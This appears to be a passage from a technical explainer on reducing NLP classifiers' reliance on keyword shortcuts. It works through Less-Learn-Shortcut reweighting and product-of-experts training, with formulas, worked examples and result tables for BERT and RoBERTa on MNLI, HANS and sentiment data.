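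The gain may still overstate how much the dependence fell, because the same process produced the training and test edits. For instance, the two judges had to assume that anything the premise doesn't mention is absent from the scene, and ELECTRA may partly have learned that convention. Edits written by people would make a better test.

The balancing is also incomplete. The edits produce only entailments and contradictions, so "nobody is" still never appears with a neutral label. A model can therefore use the phrase to rule out one of the three labels, and the consistency score doesn't measure this because the test has no neutral pairs containing the phrase.

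### Giving less weight to biased examples

Less-Learn-Shortcut, the method of Yanrui Du and colleagues, leaves the data alone and reduces the penalty on biased examples. It first gives each biased word a score:

b_w = max_c d(w, c) + α f_w

Here d(w, c) is the word's biased degree for label c, f_w is the number of examples containing the word, and α sets how much frequency matters. An example's score b_e is the average over its biased words. (If a biased word and lexical overlap favour different labels, the method uses the lowest word score instead.) The method then multiplies the example's penalty by

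weight = 1 − β · (b_e − b_min) / (b_max − b_min)

where b_min and b_max are the lowest and highest scores of any biased example, and β controls how small the weight can get. Take "handy", which has the label "same meaning" in 33 of its 35 examples. With α = 0, β = 0.5 and scores ranging from 0.8 to 1, a question pair whose only biased word is "handy" gets

1 − 0.5 × (0.943 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.64

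It therefore counts about two thirds as much as a pair with no biased word. With the same settings, "float" (5 out of 5) gets 0.5, although the evidence that it predicts a label is much weaker. The frequency term can correct for this.

The two counterexamples for "handy" get the same reduced weight as the other 33 pairs. In the logistic regression with one word per text, this slows the growth of the word's weight but doesn't change its final value, because the upward and downward pushes on it shrink equally.

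A simple reweighting that Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used as a baseline treats counterexamples differently. It starts with a bias-only model, which sees nothing but the suspected cue, and weights each example by 1 minus the probability which that model gives to the correct label. If the cue is "handy", the 33 typical pairs get a weight of 2/35 and the two exceptions get 33/35:

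33 × 2/35 = 2 × 33/35 ≈ 1.89

Both labels now have the same total weight, so the word no longer predicts either.

Yanrui Du and colleagues report these results for BERT:

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary training | Less-Learn-Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| SNLI | HANS | 57.7% | 59.3% |
| MNLI | MNLI | 84.2% | 84.5% |
| MNLI | HANS | 52.0% | 52.2% |
| Chinese reviews | Reviews from the same source | 95.5% | 95.5% |
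| Chinese reviews | Adversarial sentiment set | 65.8% | 67.5% |

(The sentiment figures are for a version without the frequency term.)

The method barely lowers ordinary accuracy, but the gains are small. The lack of change after MNLI training makes sense, since hardly any MNLI examples count as biased and the rest keep their full weight. The 1.6-point gain on HANS after SNLI training is weak evidence about keywords, since a method that retrained BERT on examples it had forgotten during training reached 61.5% without using word counts. The sentiment result is better evidence because lexical overlap can't affect a task with a single text, but the score alone doesn't show which words had caused the corrected errors.

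### Product of experts

Clark and colleagues mainly studied ways to train a model together with the bias-only one. In a product of experts, the bias-only model learns first and then stays fixed. For each example it gives a probability b to every label, the main model gives a probability p, and the two combine as

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Product of experts multiplies the main model's probability for each label by the probability from a model that uses only the keyword shortcuts, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Training adjusts the main model to reduce the loss on these combined probabilities, p̂. At test time, the main model works alone.

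Suppose that, for a pair containing "nobody", the bias-only model assigns a probability of 0.9 to contradiction and 0.05 to each of the other two labels, while the main model assigns equal probability to all three. If the pair is a contradiction, p̂ for the correct label is already 0.9, so the error is 0.1, compared with 0.67 for the main model alone. The main model therefore learns little about "nobody" from this pair. If the pair is an entailment, the error is 0.95, and the main model has to find evidence in the rest of the text to reduce it.

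The formula assumes that, for a given label, the cue is independent of everything else in the example. Clark and colleagues tested it by planting a digit, a cue much like a keyword, at the start of MNLI hypotheses. When the digit matched the correct label 80% of the time, the product of experts worked well. They then added a mark at the end of the hypothesis to show whether the digit was reliable. On examples where the digit was random, the main model overcorrected, giving the label the digit suggested a probability of 22.5% instead of about 33%. A variant that learns how far to trust the bias-only model on each example came much closer, at 34.5%.

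Their simple reweighting failed in another case, where the digit matched the correct label only 3% of the time and so nearly ruled out one label. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal. "Nobody is" in Román Jaimes's edited pairs is a cue of this kind.

### Results from 2026

Ravuru and Srivastava tried several of these methods on MNLI, using the patterns that had passed UNMASK's causal test. The most successful on HANS was a product of experts with extra weights that even out how often each pattern occurs with each label. SCER, a method that adjusts the model's internal vectors, targeted only negation.

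They also report accuracy on the 87 neutral pairs in MNLI's matched development set that contain a negation word. They treat this figure as secondary because the methods directly target negation, but for the same reason it is more informative about keywords than HANS.

| Method | BERT: HANS | BERT: neutral with negation | RoBERTa: HANS | RoBERTa: neutral with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4% | 62.1% | 74.5% | 71.3% |
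| Product of experts | 63.8% | 71.3% | 78.0% | 77.0% |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0% | 73.2% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| SCER | 59.6% | 73.9% | 75.3% | 77.0% |

The best method raised BERT's score on HANS by 12.58 points to 64.99%, and RoBERTa's by 4.08 points to 78.56%. BERT lost at most 1.2 points on MNLI. Three of the nine patterns used for BERT are forms of word overlap, so a gain on HANS is expected. But BERT also reached 60.5%, in a single run, when the bias-only model used ten single words instead of the patterns. The MNLI counterexamples counted by McCoy and colleagues suggest that weakening a negation shortcut may also make the overlap rule easier to unlearn. Or a product of experts may help somewhat with any crude bias-only model.

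The negation column gives better evidence of reduced dependence on keywords. These neutral pairs had the lowest accuracy of the six combinations of label and negation, so the models didn't improve on them by giving up on contradictions. With SCER, RoBERTa gained 5.7 points on these pairs but only 0.8 on HANS, so the improvement would have been hard to see from HANS alone. The evidence is limited, though, because BERT's 11.9-point gain amounts to about ten pairs.

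Ravuru and Srivastava also measured how much BERT's probabilities still changed when they edited the patterns out. Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the model's last layer on balanced groups, reduced the average change by 62%, but BERT's accuracy on neutral pairs with negation fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. The 62% average also combines negation with overlap, so it doesn't isolate the effect of keywords.

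For sentiment, seven of the eight methods for debiasing on opinion words left BERT's accuracy on IMDB within half a point of its original 92.07%. None of the patterns was an irrelevant word like "Spielberg", so the experiment doesn't show whether these methods work on such words. The eighth method, LEACE, erases information about the patterns from the model's internal vectors. It lowered BERT's accuracy to 72.2% on IMDB and by about 15 points on MNLI, presumably because opinion words and negations are also real evidence for the correct label.

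The milder methods don't seem to erase such information. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's vectors whether a pair contained a known cue, such as a negation word or complete word overlap. In general, the more a method had debiased a model, the more easily the classifiers could detect the cue. For overlap, their measure of how easily the cue could be detected, on which 1 means no information, rose from 3.2 in an ordinary BERT to as much as 4.9 in debiased ones. Accuracy on the matching HANS pairs whose label is not entailment also rose, from 39% to about 75%. A better score on HANS therefore doesn't mean that a model's vectors no longer contain information about the cue, which the model may have to detect to correct for it.

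### Compared with a better pretrained model

On HANS, choosing a better pretrained model helps more than debiasing. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, RoBERTa without debiasing scored 22.1 points higher than BERT without debiasing, and 9.5 points higher than BERT with the best debiasing method. RoBERTa also scores higher than BERT on MNLI, where debiasing lowers BERT's score by about a point.

RoBERTa's advantage over debiased BERT disappears on the neutral pairs with negation. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa gained 9.2 points, while debiasing BERT gained up to 11.9. The gap between those gains amounts to two or three pairs. Doing both gave the highest score, 77.0%.

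In the Chinese sentiment experiments by Yanrui Du and colleagues, a larger model didn't help. After ordinary training, the large RoBERTa scored 65.3% on the adversarial set and the smaller BERT scored 65.8%. Training with Less-Learn-Shortcut raised both scores by about one or two percentage points.
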